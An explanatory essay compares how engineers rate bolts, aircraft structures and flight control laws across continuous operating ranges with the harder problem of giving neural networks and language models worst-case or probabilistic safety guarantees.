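# Rating a system over a whole range of inputs: AI safety compared with conventional reliability engineering

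## What a safety rating promises and when a few tests are enough

Reliability engineering studies how often products fail and how to make them fail less. Its practitioners routinely produce ratings, such as a torque figure for a bolt or a temperature range for a capacitor. Each rating is based on a fairly small number of tests and on knowledge of how the product behaves between and beyond the tested conditions. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, would like similar ratings for neural networks but mostly lack that knowledge. Engineers make a neural network by letting an algorithm adjust millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Nobody has a theory of the finished network to match the theory of a steel bar, yet the network may have to behave acceptably on any photograph or any paragraph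 of text.

A bolt has to hold at each of the infinitely many loads up to its rated limit, just as a neural network has to be right on every input. Conventional engineers therefore also make claims about far more conditions than they test, and the comparison with AI safety depends on what justifies those claims.

A *system* is whatever the rating is about, such as a rod, a program, or a car with its software. An *operating condition* is a particular setting of everything outside the system that affects its behaviour, such as load, temperature or input data. The *input space* is the set of all inputs or operating conditions the system could encounter. A *specification* states which outputs or behaviours are acceptable for which inputs. A *rating* is a published claim that the system meets its specification within stated limits. This definition is close to official usage. Electropedia's *rated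 value* (2001), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, describes a value "established for a specified set of operating conditions". IALA's *Rating (of a machine or apparatus)*, from a dictionary for people who look after lighthouses and buoys, adds that the manufacturer assigns the figures, which makes the manufacturer answerable for them.

### The rod and the bear

The researcher David Manheim bases an argument about AI on how safety ratings work in his LessWrong essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*. His example is a metal rod, which its maker might rate for a certain load, length of time and temperature range. Engineers can test all of these. The rod fails if it leaves its permitted range of behaviour at a given load and temperature, and it may well pass for one temperature range and fail for another. Which range matters depends on the machine the rod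 goes into.

Manheim argues that language models, the systems behind chatbots, have nothing like this. Their uses are open-ended, people keep finding new classes of failure, and nobody has written down what a model must never do or where people must not use it. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, checks for known failures, but testers have no agreed standard to measure them against. Manheim concluded that verifying a model's safety is "meaningless" without a standard, and that a model released with no indication of what it is safe for is unsafe.

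Several commenters thought this went too far. One asked readers to imagine the same rod in the same car, with and without an existing safety standard. The car is equally safe either way, though using the rod without the standard would be foolish. Another pointed out that people talk sensibly about when a grizzly bear is safe, even though there is no explicit standard for it. Something can be safe or unsafe whether or not we know it. There was also an objection to the word "meaningless". Outside evaluators had tried and failed to get GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to do dangerous things, which is surely some evidence that it is hard to make the model do them.

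Manheim partly conceded the objection to his wording and suggested a longer title, which said in effect that if nobody can say in what specific ways a system would be unsafe, nobody can claim that it is safe in those ways. He replied to the point about GPT-4 that anyone who can recognise a dangerous behaviour already has some idea of what unsafe means. That seems right, and it leaves less disagreement than the thread's tone suggests. The commenters are right that safety is a fact about the rod or the bear, but a rating is a claim, and Manheim is right that it has to specify what is being claimed. A partial specification, such as "does not help anyone build a bomb", supports a partial rating.

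Even a full specification rarely demands perfection. The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls it a common misconception that a system is either safe or unsafe. In the report, safety risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system counts as safe when that risk is below a level that society will tolerate. That level depends on the setting, so the same aircraft can have different thresholds in military and airline use.

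One commenter wrote in passing that rods are simple enough that very little information describes almost all of their behaviour. This point matters more for what follows than the dispute over terminology.

### One function, judged everywhere

People sometimes contrast safety at a point with safety over a "function space". In mathematics, a function space is a set of functions, such as all continuous functions on the interval from 0 to 1. A trained network with fixed parameters is a single function that maps each input to an output. (If the program makes random choices, the random seed can be counted as part of the input.) So people who use the phrase usually mean that this one function has to meet its specification over its whole input space.

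The mathematicians' sense is still useful because a tester does not know in advance which function the system computes. The tester starts with a set of candidate functions, and each test eliminates those that disagree with the result. Testing can stop when all the remaining candidates would meet the specification. For example, if a rod stretches in proportion to its load, the candidates are straight lines through zero. One measurement fixes the slope, and the engineer then knows the stretch at every other load in the range where the proportionality holds. One test is enough here because the engineer already knew from physics that the function was a straight line, which eliminated most of the candidates before the test.

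How much testing is enough also depends on the claim. Suppose the maker of a rod is choosing between three lines for the data sheet:

- The rod holds at every load up to 10 kilonewtons and every temperature from −20 to 50 °C.
- In this factory's use, fewer than one lift in a million breaks the rod.
- Rods from this production line hold 14 kilonewtons on average.

The line about every load is a *worst-case guarantee*, meaning that the specification holds for every input in a stated region. The line about the factory is a *probabilistic guarantee*, meaning that failure is rarer than a stated rate when inputs come from a stated distribution. The remaining line is an average. Suppose someone finds a load and temperature, inside the limits, at which the rod snaps. That input is a *counterexample*, and a single one refutes the worst-case guarantee. If that combination almost never occurs in the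 factory, the probabilistic guarantee still holds and the average hardly changes.

Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, put the distinction in symbols. Let F be the set of inputs on which a program fails and D the distribution of inputs in use. Verification asks whether F is empty. Reliability estimation asks how much probability D places on F, and the reliability is

μ = 1 − D(F).

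A counterexample shows that F is not empty but gives no information about μ. For example, suppose testers of an airliner's terrain warning find a combination of altitude, descent rate and distance to the ground at which the alarm sounds too late. That establishes the fault, but a certification authority also has to know how often the fleet flies into that combination.

Faults can differ enormously in how often they cause failures. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a classic study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. A count of bugs is therefore close to useless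 for a probabilistic guarantee, but a 5,000-year fault violates a worst-case guarantee as much as any other fault does.

Machine learning most readily produces averages, since the standard way to train a model is to minimise its average error over the training examples. Varshney (2016) noted in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* that if doctors will use a diagnostic model on only a handful of patients, its maximum error matters more than its average error. Designers of public benchmarks often pick hard questions on purpose, so the share of wrong answers does not estimate how often any particular user will meet one. The National Academies observe that an error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while engineers of critical subsystems work to failure rates below 10^−9.

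### What lets an engineer skip most of the tests

The simplest property that lets a few tests cover a whole range is monotonicity, meaning that a change in one direction only ever makes things worse. If more load is always worse for the rod, passing a test at the maximum load means it will pass at every smaller load. If heat is also always worse, one test at maximum load and maximum temperature covers every combination of the two. The same reasoning works for any number of inputs, as long as each has a known bad direction. Often one input has no single bad direction, as with temperature for the many steels that grow brittle in the cold and weak in the heat. If strength rises to a single peak as the temperature goes up and then falls, the weakest point must be at one end of the range, so the engineer tests both ends. With d inputs of this kind, there are 2^d combinations of endpoints to test,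 which is practical for three inputs but not for a hundred.

Without monotonicity, an engineer can fall back on a limit to how fast the output changes. Call the limit L. Scale every input so that it runs from 0 to 1, and suppose that when no input moves by more than h, the output moves by no more than L times h. Mathematicians call such a function Lipschitz-continuous. The other quantity needed is the *margin*, the distance between the behaviour measured or predicted and the point of failure. (Varshney separates the margin, a difference, from the safety factor, a ratio. A rod that breaks at 15 kilonewtons and carries 10 has a margin of 5 and a factor of 1.5.)

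Say the specification allows the rod to bend by 5 millimetres, and every test shows a bend of 4. The margin m is 1 millimetre. Say also that L is 20 millimetres over the full range of loads. Near a tested load, the bend needs a change in load of at least m/L, here 0.05, before it can use up the margin. So each test settles a stretch of width 2m/L, here 0.1, and ten evenly spaced tests settle everything from 0 to 1. With two inputs each test settles a square and the engineer needs a hundred of them. In general, for d inputs, the count is about

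(L/2m)^d.

With L/2m = 10, one input takes 10 tests and five inputs take 100,000. A machine running a billion tests a second could test a system with sixteen inputs in a year. A small colour picture, 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, has 3,072 inputs and would take 10^3072 tests.

In the worst case, no placement of the tests does better than an even grid. *Intrinsic complexity of Black-Box Optimization* (Nesterov, 2012) proves this by imagining an opponent who can choose the function after seeing where the tests fell. In the rod example, the opponent answers every test with the same safe 4 millimetres. If the input space is divided into equal cells slightly wider than 2m/L, and there are fewer tests than cells, some cell contains no test. The opponent puts a spike there that climbs at the permitted rate L and just passes the limit at the centre of the cell. The function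 with the spike still matches every test result. Nesterov's theorem is about finding the lowest value of a function to within a tolerance, but the count is the same with the margin in place of the tolerance. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (Danilova, Dvurechensky and colleagues, 2020) gives the same kind of bound for methods that also measure the slope at each tested point, so measuring slopes does not remove the problem.

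If no L is known, no finite number of evaluations can guarantee finding a point where the function's value is within one half of its minimum. A Stanford University (2020) lecture on optimisation shows this for a function of a single variable with values between 0 and 1. The function may drop to zero at a single untested point. Continuity alone does not help, because a continuous function can still have an arbitrarily narrow dip.

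The base matters as much as the exponent, though arguments about AI focus mostly on the exponent. Doubling the margin divides the number of tests by 2^d. If the margin is large enough that L/2m is 1, a single test in the middle of the input space covers the whole space, however many inputs there are. This is why an overbuilt structure is easy to rate.

One fair objection to the figure of 10^3072 is that it assumes all the inputs matter about equally. *A Lipschitz Matrix for Parameter Reduction in Computational Science* (2019) replaces the single number L with a matrix, which can represent an output that changes quickly in some directions and hardly at all in others. The number of tests needed is then the number of small balls it takes to cover the input space after the matrix has stretched and flattened it. A function with a thousand inputs that depends on only three combinations of them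 needs about as many tests as a function of three inputs. Also, most of those 10^3072 pictures look like television static, so no one cares about them.

The tester still has to say which directions matter and which pictures count. Mechanics answers this for a rod, but nobody has the answer for images. The National Academies committee remarks that in data from cameras and similar sensors every input lies far from every other, so it is hard even to define what it would mean for a set of examples to cover the space. A learned component also lacks the written functional specification that a conventional component has. It has training examples instead, and these can never include every combination of inputs. Safety then rests on assuming what the committee calls "a form of smoothness", meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. L plays this role for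 the rod. The committee adds that such behaviour is inherently difficult for some learning algorithms.

### Counting trials instead of covering the space

Probabilistic guarantees escape the exponent altogether. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use. Draw n inputs independently from that same use. The chance that all n go well is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would be a strange piece of luck, so ask which values of p would give a clean run a chance of at least 5 per cent:

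(1 − p)^n ≥ 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, so taking logarithms shows that p is at most about 3/n. Three thousand trials without a failure therefore support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Medical researchers use this rule for side effects that they have not yet observed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling the results of drug studies, recommends it for samples larger than thirty and warns that observing no events does not mean that the drug never causes them.

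This derivation does not depend on the number of inputs d, so three thousand trials without a failure give the same bound on the failure rate for a rod with two inputs as for an image classifier with 3,072. The number of trials needed does grow as the target failure rate shrinks. Showing that the rate is below 10^−9 takes about three billion trials without a failure.

Knowing something about the system can also reduce the number of tests needed. Ray and Thakkar describe a small monitoring program whose input is a whole number, with small numbers far more common than large ones. A fault can occur only when the number is 50 or more, which happens in about 0.57 per cent of uses, and only if a further condition holds that is too difficult for automated reasoning. Plain sampling wastes nearly all its runs on small numbers. Their tool first proves, in one step, that no input below 50 can trigger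 the fault, which rules it out for 99.43 per cent of uses without further testing. The tool then samples only from the larger numbers, where each run is as useful as about 175 ordinary ones.

The 3/n bound also depends on conditions that are easy to violate. Zhao states that the trials must be independent, the system must stay the same throughout, and whoever judges the outcomes must do so correctly. Two thousand similar trials may provide far less information than two thousand independent ones. Most importantly, the inputs must come from the *operational profile*, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a probability distribution over the inputs to a system. Testers may try suspicious inputs more often than users would, but they must then reweight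 the results to match the profile, which requires knowing it.

The profile depends on the user as well as the product. A route planner might fail on every trip that includes a ferry. For a city driver, that is one trip in 10,000, so 3,000 trial trips drawn from city driving will probably show no failure. The resulting bound of one failure in 1,000 trips is correct for the city driver. But for an islander who takes a ferry on every tenth trip, the same program fails 100 times as often as the bound allows.

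*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. The National Academies committee lists three causes. The training data may not cover all of the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the maker says the system is meant to work. The data may come from simulations that differ from reality. Or the mix of cases may change. Learning algorithms reach a low overall error partly by doing worse on rare cases, so errors become more frequent when those cases become common. The committee's example is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed where the patients are mostly veterans or rural residents.

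A bolt can also meet a load outside its rating, but an engineer knows in advance that load matters and can measure it on site. With a learned component, it may be unclear what has changed in the inputs, or whether anything has. The committee proposes detectors that raise an alarm when an input looks unfamiliar. Their designers have to assume that the training data already vary in every way the unfamiliar inputs will differ, and the committee concedes that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

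## Bolts and airframes: rating a continuous range from selected tests

A torque figure is one of the simplest ratings. When a mechanic tightens a bolt, the bolt stretches slightly and clamps the parts together like a very stiff spring. Engineers call the tension in the stretched bolt the *preload*. Too little preload lets the parts slip or separate, and too much stretches the bolt permanently. A mechanic cannot see the tension, so the manual gives a torque, which is how hard to turn the wrench.

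### From a torque to a tension

Take an M10 bolt of class 8.8, a common steel bolt 10 millimetres across. For this class and size, Fastenal's *Mechanical Properties of Metric Fasteners* (2009) lists a minimum proof strength of 580 megapascals, a minimum yield strength of 640 and a minimum tensile strength of 800. The bolt must carry the proof stress without stretching permanently. At the yield strength permanent stretching sets in, and at the tensile strength the bolt breaks. The thread cuts into the metal, so the area that carries the load is only 58.0 square millimetres, a figure that appears in Boltport's *ISO 10684 Specification*. One megapascal is one newton per square millimetre, so the proof load is

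58 × 580 = 33,640 newtons,

or 33.6 kilonewtons. The same arithmetic gives 37.1 kilonewtons for yield and 46.4 for breaking.

Suppose the designer aims for 75 per cent of the proof load, about 25.2 kilonewtons. The usual formula for the torque is

T = K · F · d,

where F is the tension, d the diameter of the bolt and K a number that depends mostly on friction. With K = 0.2, the torque comes to 0.2 × 25,230 × 0.010, or 50.5 newton metres.

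Two bolts tightened to the same torque rarely have the same tension. NASA (2021), in its standard for threaded fasteners in spaceflight, ranks torque as the cheapest and least accurate of the common ways to set a preload. If the tension can be 30 per cent too high, the tightest bolt carries 32.8 kilonewtons, just below the proof load. For joints that still work if the parts briefly separate, NASA requires designers who lack better statistics to assume a scatter of at least 25 per cent with lubricant and 35 per cent without. At those minimums, the lubricated bolt could reach 31.5 kilonewtons. The dry one could reach 34.1, which is above the proof load but below yield. So 50 newton metres is a reasonable rating for a lubricated bolt whose K really is 0.2, but slightly too high for a dry one.

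Engineers find the relation between torque and tension by experiment. NASA requires tests on at least six sets of hardware with the same thread, materials and lubricant as the real joint, and recommends tightening each set three times. Where the grease is applied also matters, because greasing only the underside of the bolt's head gives noticeably different results from greasing the nut as well.

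### How eighteen tests cover every load

In use, something pulls on the joint. NASA's formula for the tension in the bolt is then

preload + nφP,

where P is the outside pull, φ is the bolt's share of the joint's total stiffness, and n depends on where in the joint the pull enters. Say that nφ is 0.2. A pull of 10 kilonewtons adds 2 to the tension in the bolt and takes 8 off the force that clamps the parts.

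The joint can now fail in two ways. A bolt that ends up too tight, with a preload of 32.8 kilonewtons, can take only 4.3 more before it yields, and it reaches that point when the pull on the joint is 21.6. A bolt that ends up 30 per cent too loose has a preload of 17.7, from which NASA deducts another 5 per cent because the metal surfaces settle into each other. With the remaining 16.8, a pull of 21.0 opens the joint. The designer applies a safety factor of 1.5 to the smaller pull and can rate the joint for up to 14 kilonewtons.

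This rating covers every pull from 0 to 14 kilonewtons and every preload within 30 per cent of the target. The designer has checked two combinations, the tightest bolt and the slackest, each at full pull. The designer knows from the formula that more pull always adds tension and reduces clamping, so no combination in between is worse. The margin covers the formula's small errors.

The guarantee covers the worst case only within the band of preloads, and the band is statistical. Where NASA's designers do not use the default figures, they choose a band that contains 90 per cent of preloads, at 95 per cent confidence. Up to a tenth of the bolts may therefore be tighter or looser than the band allows, which is one reason to keep a safety factor.

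ISO (2013), in its standard for the strength of steel bolts, also gives a normal temperature range of −50 to +150 °C and advises anyone using bolts outside it to consult an experienced metallurgist. Within that range, the designer still has to calculate how the preload changes if the bolt and the parts it clamps expand at different rates.

### Friction, fatigue and resonance

K is the weakest part of the calculation. Barrett (1990), in *Fastener Torque*, part of a NASA design manual, warns against using 0.2 "blindly" and considers 0.15 more typical of steel on steel. With K = 0.15, the same 50.5 newton metres produces 33.6 kilonewtons. That is exactly the proof load, with nothing left for scatter. Barrett also calculated K for several coefficients of friction, taking the thread and the bolt's head to have the same one. For the M10 bolt, these values give roughly the following tensions:

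| Coefficient of friction | K | Tension at 50.5 N·m | State of the bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.074 | 68 kN | breaks before reaching this torque |
| 0.10 | 0.133 | 38 kN | past yield |
| 0.15 | 0.189 | 27 kN | close to the target |
| 0.20 | 0.250 | 20 kN | slack, but within the 30 per cent band |

A mechanic who oils a thread that the designer assumed was dry can therefore ruin the bolt even with an accurate wrench. This is a small example of distribution shift, and the wrench reading doesn't show it. A designer who distrusts K can pay for a better measurement. Barrett's table lists an accuracy of 25 per cent for a torque wrench and 1 per cent for strain gauges, which measure the stretch in the bolt directly and cost about thirteen times as much.

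Fatigue is a different kind of problem because it depends on past loads as well as the present one. Damage from repeated stress accumulates, so a bolt that holds a pull of 14 kilonewtons today may crack after ten million pulls of 8 kilonewtons. The test therefore has to include the load history. A lower torque is not safer either. While the parts stay clamped, the bolt in the example carries only a fifth of each pull, but once a slack joint opens, the bolt carries all of any additional load. *Methodology for Determining Limit Torques for Threaded Fasteners*, a paper in NASA's archive, lists better fatigue resistance and resistance to loosening among the benefits of a high preload.

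Resonance is a more direct example of interpolation failing. A weight on a spring, shaken at half its natural frequency, moves about 1.3 times as far as the same force would push it if applied steadily. At one and a half times the natural frequency, it moves 0.8 times as far. At the natural frequency, with damping at 2 per cent of the level that would stop the vibration altogether, it moves 25 times as far. An engineer who tested only the frequencies on either side would see nothing wrong. Engineers therefore need to calculate or measure the natural frequency, then test the machine there or keep it from operating there.

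### The corners of the flight envelope

An airliner has more inputs than a bolt, including speed, altitude, weight, the distribution of fuel and how hard the pilot pulls. Designers draw much of this as an envelope, a chart of speed against *load factor*, which is lift divided by weight and equals 1 in steady level flight. For large transport aircraft, US rules put the top of the envelope at a load factor of at least 2.5 and the bottom at −1 for most speeds. The right-hand edge is the design dive speed, which is faster than pilots fly in normal service. The wing's maximum lift sets the left-hand edge. That maximum grows with the square of the speed, so an aircraft that stalls at 100 knots in level flight cannot reach a load factor of 2.5 below 158 knots.

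Engineers calculate the loads for many combinations rather than testing every point inside the chart. For each part of the structure, they pick out the critical load cases, the combinations that stress it most. These usually lie on an edge or at a corner, but the right corner is not always obvious. The weight of fuel in the wings partly offsets the lift, so an aircraft with a heavy fuselage and nearly empty wing tanks can have more bending at the wing root than a heavier aircraft with full tanks.

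Engineers then add a fixed margin for strength. *Limit load* is the largest load they expect in service. *Strength and deformation* (2010), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires the structure to carry limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and 1.5 times limit load for at least three seconds without failing. An aircraft with a limit of 2.5 must therefore survive the loads of 3.75. The margin can cover a somewhat low load estimate or a panel somewhat weaker than average. It does not protect against failures that don't depend on exceeding a load, such as *flutter*.

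Flutter is a vibration that draws energy from the airflow. Below a certain speed, the air damps a wing's vibrations. Above that speed, each swing takes more energy from the air than the damping removes, and the swings grow until something breaks. *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), traces the agency's flutter rule back to 1931. The original version required that "no surface shall show any signs of flutter or appreciable vibration" in any condition of flight. This covered the whole input space, but the rule gave no method for checking compliance.

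Later rules added a safety margin. By the time of the Lockheed Electra, the rule reprinted in the FAA's *Flutter, deformation, and vibration* (2022) required freedom from flutter at every speed up to 1.2 times the design dive speed, but allowed a smaller margin if the aircraft was unlikely to reach that speed. Manufacturers had to show compliance by calculation, vibration tests or other tests. The current margin is 15 per cent above the dive speed at every altitude. Aerodynamic forces grow with the square of speed, so 20 per cent more speed means 44 per cent more force, and 15 per cent more speed means 32 per cent more force. Test pilots don't need to fly in this extra region because calculations cover it. Engineers can check the calculations against wind-tunnel models and flights within the envelope.

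### The Electra

The Electra was a new airliner with four turbine engines that drove large propellers. On 29 September 1959 a Braniff Electra lost its left wing near Buffalo, Texas. All 34 people aboard died, according to the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Braniff Airways, Inc., Lockheed Electra, N 9705C* (1961). On 17 March 1960 a Northwest Electra lost its right wing near Cannelton, Indiana, and all 63 aboard died.

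Both aircraft appear to have been within their limits. The Braniff flight engineer had logged 275 knots nine minutes before the wing failed, and the FAA's *Lockheed L-188 Electra* gives the maximum cruising speed at the time as 324 knots. According to the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Northwest Airlines Lockheed Electra, N 121US* (1961), the Northwest aircraft was within its weight and balance limits, and laboratory examination of the wreckage found no fatigue cracks or substandard metal. However, it flew into severe clear-air turbulence that neither forecast available to the crew had mentioned.

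A spinning propeller is a gyroscope. If a gust tips its axis, the axis wobbles in a circle instead of springing straight back, which engineers call *whirl mode*. On an intact Electra, the stiff engine mounts damped the wobble quickly. A damaged mount was less stiff, which reduced the damping and brought the wobble's frequency close to a natural frequency of the wing. The wobble and the wing's vibration then amplified each other. Engineers from Lockheed and NASA reproduced this in a wind tunnel by softening the outboard engine mounts on a one-eighth scale model.

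The mounts broke because pilots landed the Electra as they had landed older airliners, by cutting the power well above the runway and gliding down. Without power, the Electra's big propellers acted as brakes and no longer blew fast air over the wing, so the aircraft dropped. Hard landings were common at first, and some broke the upper mount. The engine did not droop afterwards, so the crew could not see the damage on a normal walk-round inspection.

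It is less certain that this happened to the Northwest aircraft. Just before its last flight, it landed in Chicago, and some passengers said the landing was very hard while others remembered it as normal. The Board concluded that oscillation of the outboard engine housings had caused the flutter and listed reduced stiffness and turbulence as contributing factors. In its later account, the FAA says only that the landing may have caused the loss of stiffness.

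The rule in force covered a continuous range of speeds with a generous margin, but it did not cover changes in mount stiffness, which caused the Electra to fail. The aircraft was stable with its mounts intact, but a broken mount made it in effect a different system, which nobody had rated. The FAA had difficulty finding a safe speed without knowing the mechanism. Three days after the Northwest crash, it cut the maximum cruising speed to 275 knots, the speed in the Braniff log. Five days later it cut the limit again, to 225.

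The Electra's certification also included a mistake in choosing the critical cases. Engineers had to measure vibration stresses in the propellers. They believed from experience that the inboard propellers were the critical ones, so they put instruments only on those. When the aircraft later got a different make of propeller, they measured one inboard and one outboard propeller. The stresses were higher in the outboard propeller and exceeded the acceptable level. The FAA does not present this mistake as the cause of the crashes, but it shows that testing a few critical cases is sound only if engineers have identified the right ones.

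Lockheed redesigned the mounts and engine housings and strengthened the wing, and no Electra has crashed from whirl-mode flutter since. In 1964 the FAA changed the rule to include the forces from a tilting propeller and the effects of broken structure, including broken engine mounts. These were new dimensions of the input space, and the regulator added them only after two aircraft had crashed. *Aeroelastic stability requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, still requires manufacturers to evaluate whirl modes. They must also consider the failure of any single part that supports an engine, and any combination of failures unless they can show that it is extremely improbable, which the FAA's guidance puts at less than 10^−9 per flight hour.

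### Clearing a flight control law

Many modern aircraft, especially fighters, are unstable without a computer that constantly moves the control surfaces. The *control law* is the set of formulas that turns the pilot's commands and the sensor readings into those movements. Engineers have to analyse it together with its surroundings as a *closed loop*, in which its outputs change the surroundings, which then supply its next inputs. Moving the tail changes the aircraft's motion, the sensors measure the new motion, and the computer responds.

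Before an aircraft's first flight, the manufacturer must convince the authorities that the control law works. *New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Selier, Fielding and colleagues, 2004) describes this clearance process and a European project to improve it. Engineers have to find the region of the flight envelope in which the aircraft is safe, meaning stable with a margin. They measure the margin partly by how much the strength and timing of the signals in the control loop could change before the aircraft became unstable. The required margins come from practical experience, not theory, so engineers may accept a small violation after investigating it.

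The analysis has to hold for every flight condition and every plausible error in the model of the aircraft. The mass varies, the centre of gravity moves, and wind-tunnel data are accurate only to within some tolerance. Engineers in industry usually choose a grid of speeds and altitudes, and at each grid point they try every combination of the highest and lowest values of the uncertain quantities. The number of combinations doubles with each added quantity, as in the earlier count of endpoints, and the method assumes that the worst case is among those tried.

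In *Flight Control System Validation Using Global Nonlinear Optimisation Algorithms*, Forssell and Hydén tested this assumption on ADMIRE, a simulated fighter used as a research benchmark. Its control law includes a limiter that should stop the pilot from pulling too hard. The simulated pilot made a fixed sequence of stick movements, and the researchers recorded the highest angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the highest load factor. They varied speed, altitude and five uncertain quantities, such as mass and centre of gravity.

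They compared the grid with two search algorithms. A genetic algorithm starts from random combinations, keeps those that produce the worst behaviour, and recombines and alters them. Simulated annealing makes random jumps that become more cautious as the search goes on. Each method made a separate search for each of the two peaks:

| Method | Worst angle of attack | Where | Worst load factor | Where | Simulations per search |
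|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 30.1° | Mach 0.40, 3,000 m | 9.50 | Mach 0.70, 2,000 m | 2,160 |
| Genetic algorithm | 33.3° | Mach 0.44, 2,231 m | 9.88 | Mach 0.47, 1,690 m | 737 and 722 |
| Simulated annealing | 33.2° | Mach 0.45, 2,170 m | 9.84 | Mach 0.47, 1,679 m | 392 |

Both searches found worse cases than the grid, with far fewer simulations. For the load factor, the grid also put the worst case in the wrong part of the envelope, at Mach 0.70 instead of about 0.47. The grid tried only extreme values of the five uncertain quantities, but this did no harm here, because the genetic algorithm's worst cases had them at or almost at the same extremes. The grid missed the peaks because they lay between the speeds and altitudes it tested. Forssell and Hydén do not give the aircraft's required limits, so it is unclear whether the extra three degrees would turn a pass into a failure.

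The researchers then let all sixteen quantities vary, including errors in the sensors. Annealing found an angle of attack of 38.0 degrees in 716 simulations and a load factor of 11.10 in another 716. Most of the increase came from errors in the measured Mach number. The researchers did not attempt a grid this time. Trying only the two extremes of each of the fourteen uncertain quantities at all thirty flight conditions would take 491,520 simulations. At twenty seconds each, as in their earlier grid, that would take nearly four months.

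This kind of search can find a counterexample but cannot show that none exists. Even in the smaller problem, annealing found a slightly lower peak than the genetic algorithm did, and the genetic algorithm may not have found the true peak either. The result also applies only to the one sequence of stick movements.

### Proving a whole region safe

*Structured singular value analysis*, or mu analysis, can give a worst-case guarantee for a continuous region. The analyst scales every uncertain quantity so that its range runs from −1 to 1, then stretches all the ranges together by a factor k. Mu is 1/k for the smallest k at which some combination of values makes the loop unstable. If mu is 0.5, the ranges could double before the loop became unstable. If mu is above 1, some combination inside the original ranges already makes the aircraft unstable.

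In symbols, let the matrix Δ hold the uncertain quantities and let M describe how the rest of the loop responds at one frequency. Then

μ = 1 / min{size of Δ : det(I − MΔ) = 0},

where the determinant is zero exactly when the loop can sustain an oscillation at that frequency. Computing mu exactly takes too long for large problems, so engineers calculate an upper and a lower bound. If the upper bound is below 1 at every frequency, the whole region is safe, including all the points nobody tried. A lower bound above 1 comes with a specific bad combination. If 1 lies between the bounds, the engineers do not know.

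Bates, Mannchen and colleagues, in *µ-Tools for the Clearance of Flight Control Laws*, applied this to a model of a Harrier jump jet with five uncertain quantities and seven flight conditions. In three of the seven conditions, the worst combination was not at the extremes, so the assumption that held for ADMIRE failed for the Harrier. In one of those three, the worst case had both the moment of inertia and the centre of gravity near the middle of their ranges, even though these were the second and third most influential quantities.

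The effect on the margins was modest. With the control signals disturbed in several places at once, the grid method gave a margin of 15.5 decibels in signal strength and 41.2 degrees in timing, while mu analysis gave 13.97 decibels and 37.9 degrees. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that part of this difference comes from a slightly stricter criterion in the mu calculation, so the location of the worst cases is better evidence against the grid than the size of the gap.

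Mu analysis also had a grid problem, because the engineers had to calculate mu one frequency at a time. They got a lower peak with 100 frequencies than with 50, since the 100 did not include the original 50 and happened to fall further from a narrow spike in mu. When they searched for the worst frequency instead, the upper and lower bounds on the peak were both 0.860. That was below 1, so the control law passed, but both grids had made it look further from failing than it was.

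The guarantee also applies to a simplified model. Mu analysis needs linear equations, in which doubling a disturbance doubles the response, and these describe an aircraft well only near steady flight. The F/A-18 Hornet fighter could enter an out-of-control motion called the falling leaf, in which it swings from side to side as it drops. Several aircraft were lost this way before Boeing and the US Navy's aviation command redesigned the control law (Chakraborty, Seiler and Balas, 2009, *Applications of Linear and Nonlinear Robustness Analysis Techniques*). A linear model near steady flight cannot represent such large motions.

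A later European project, in which Airbus took part, drew the same distinction between methods that can clear a whole region and methods that find violations. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* notes that a region may still be safe if a region-clearing method fails to prove it, and that a proof can be wrong if the simplified model differs too much from the full one. Airbus, which then relied mainly on grids and random sampling, wanted either a faster way to find the worst cases or a continuous cleared region instead of a finite set of points.

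In the project that Selier and colleagues describe, ten flight control specialists from the participating companies assessed five new methods and rated optimisation-based search the most promising. Although it cannot guarantee finding the worst case, they favoured it because it works with any criterion that engineers can express mathematically, including those based on the full nonlinear simulations that makers of civil aircraft mostly rely on. They also valued mu analysis because it can clear whole regions at once, but they thought its bounds too pessimistic for final clearance and recommended it for the end of the design stage or the start of clearance.

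## The Pentium division error and Ariane 5: when digital logic defeats sampling

Engineers can rate a bolt or a wing from selected tests because physics limits how it can behave between the tested conditions. In the essays *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) argued that software has no such limits. He was a computer scientist who had worked for years on software for military aircraft, and he wrote the essays when he resigned from a panel that advised the US government on computers for missile defence. He wanted to explain why nobody could trust the proposed system.

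In a system described by continuous functions, such as an analog circuit, small changes in the input always cause small changes in the output. Parnas concludes that such a system has "no hidden surprises" as long as every component stays within its normal operating range. Digital systems instead jump between separate states. Early ones had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer chips have vastly more, but manufacturers build much of a chip from many copies of a few small circuits, which they can test completely. Software isn't continuous either, and it has little of this repetition.

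Suppose a program stores a count in 16 bits, one of which marks the sign. The largest number it can hold is 32,767. Adding 1 to 32,766 gives the right answer, but adding 1 to 32,767 gives −32,768 on many computers, because the carry flips the sign bit. Tests at 10, 1,000 and 30,000 all pass without revealing the error.

A continuous response can still have a narrow spike, as resonance shows, but mechanics limits how fast a bolt's behaviour can change. In a program, any "if" statement can make the output jump after a small change in input.

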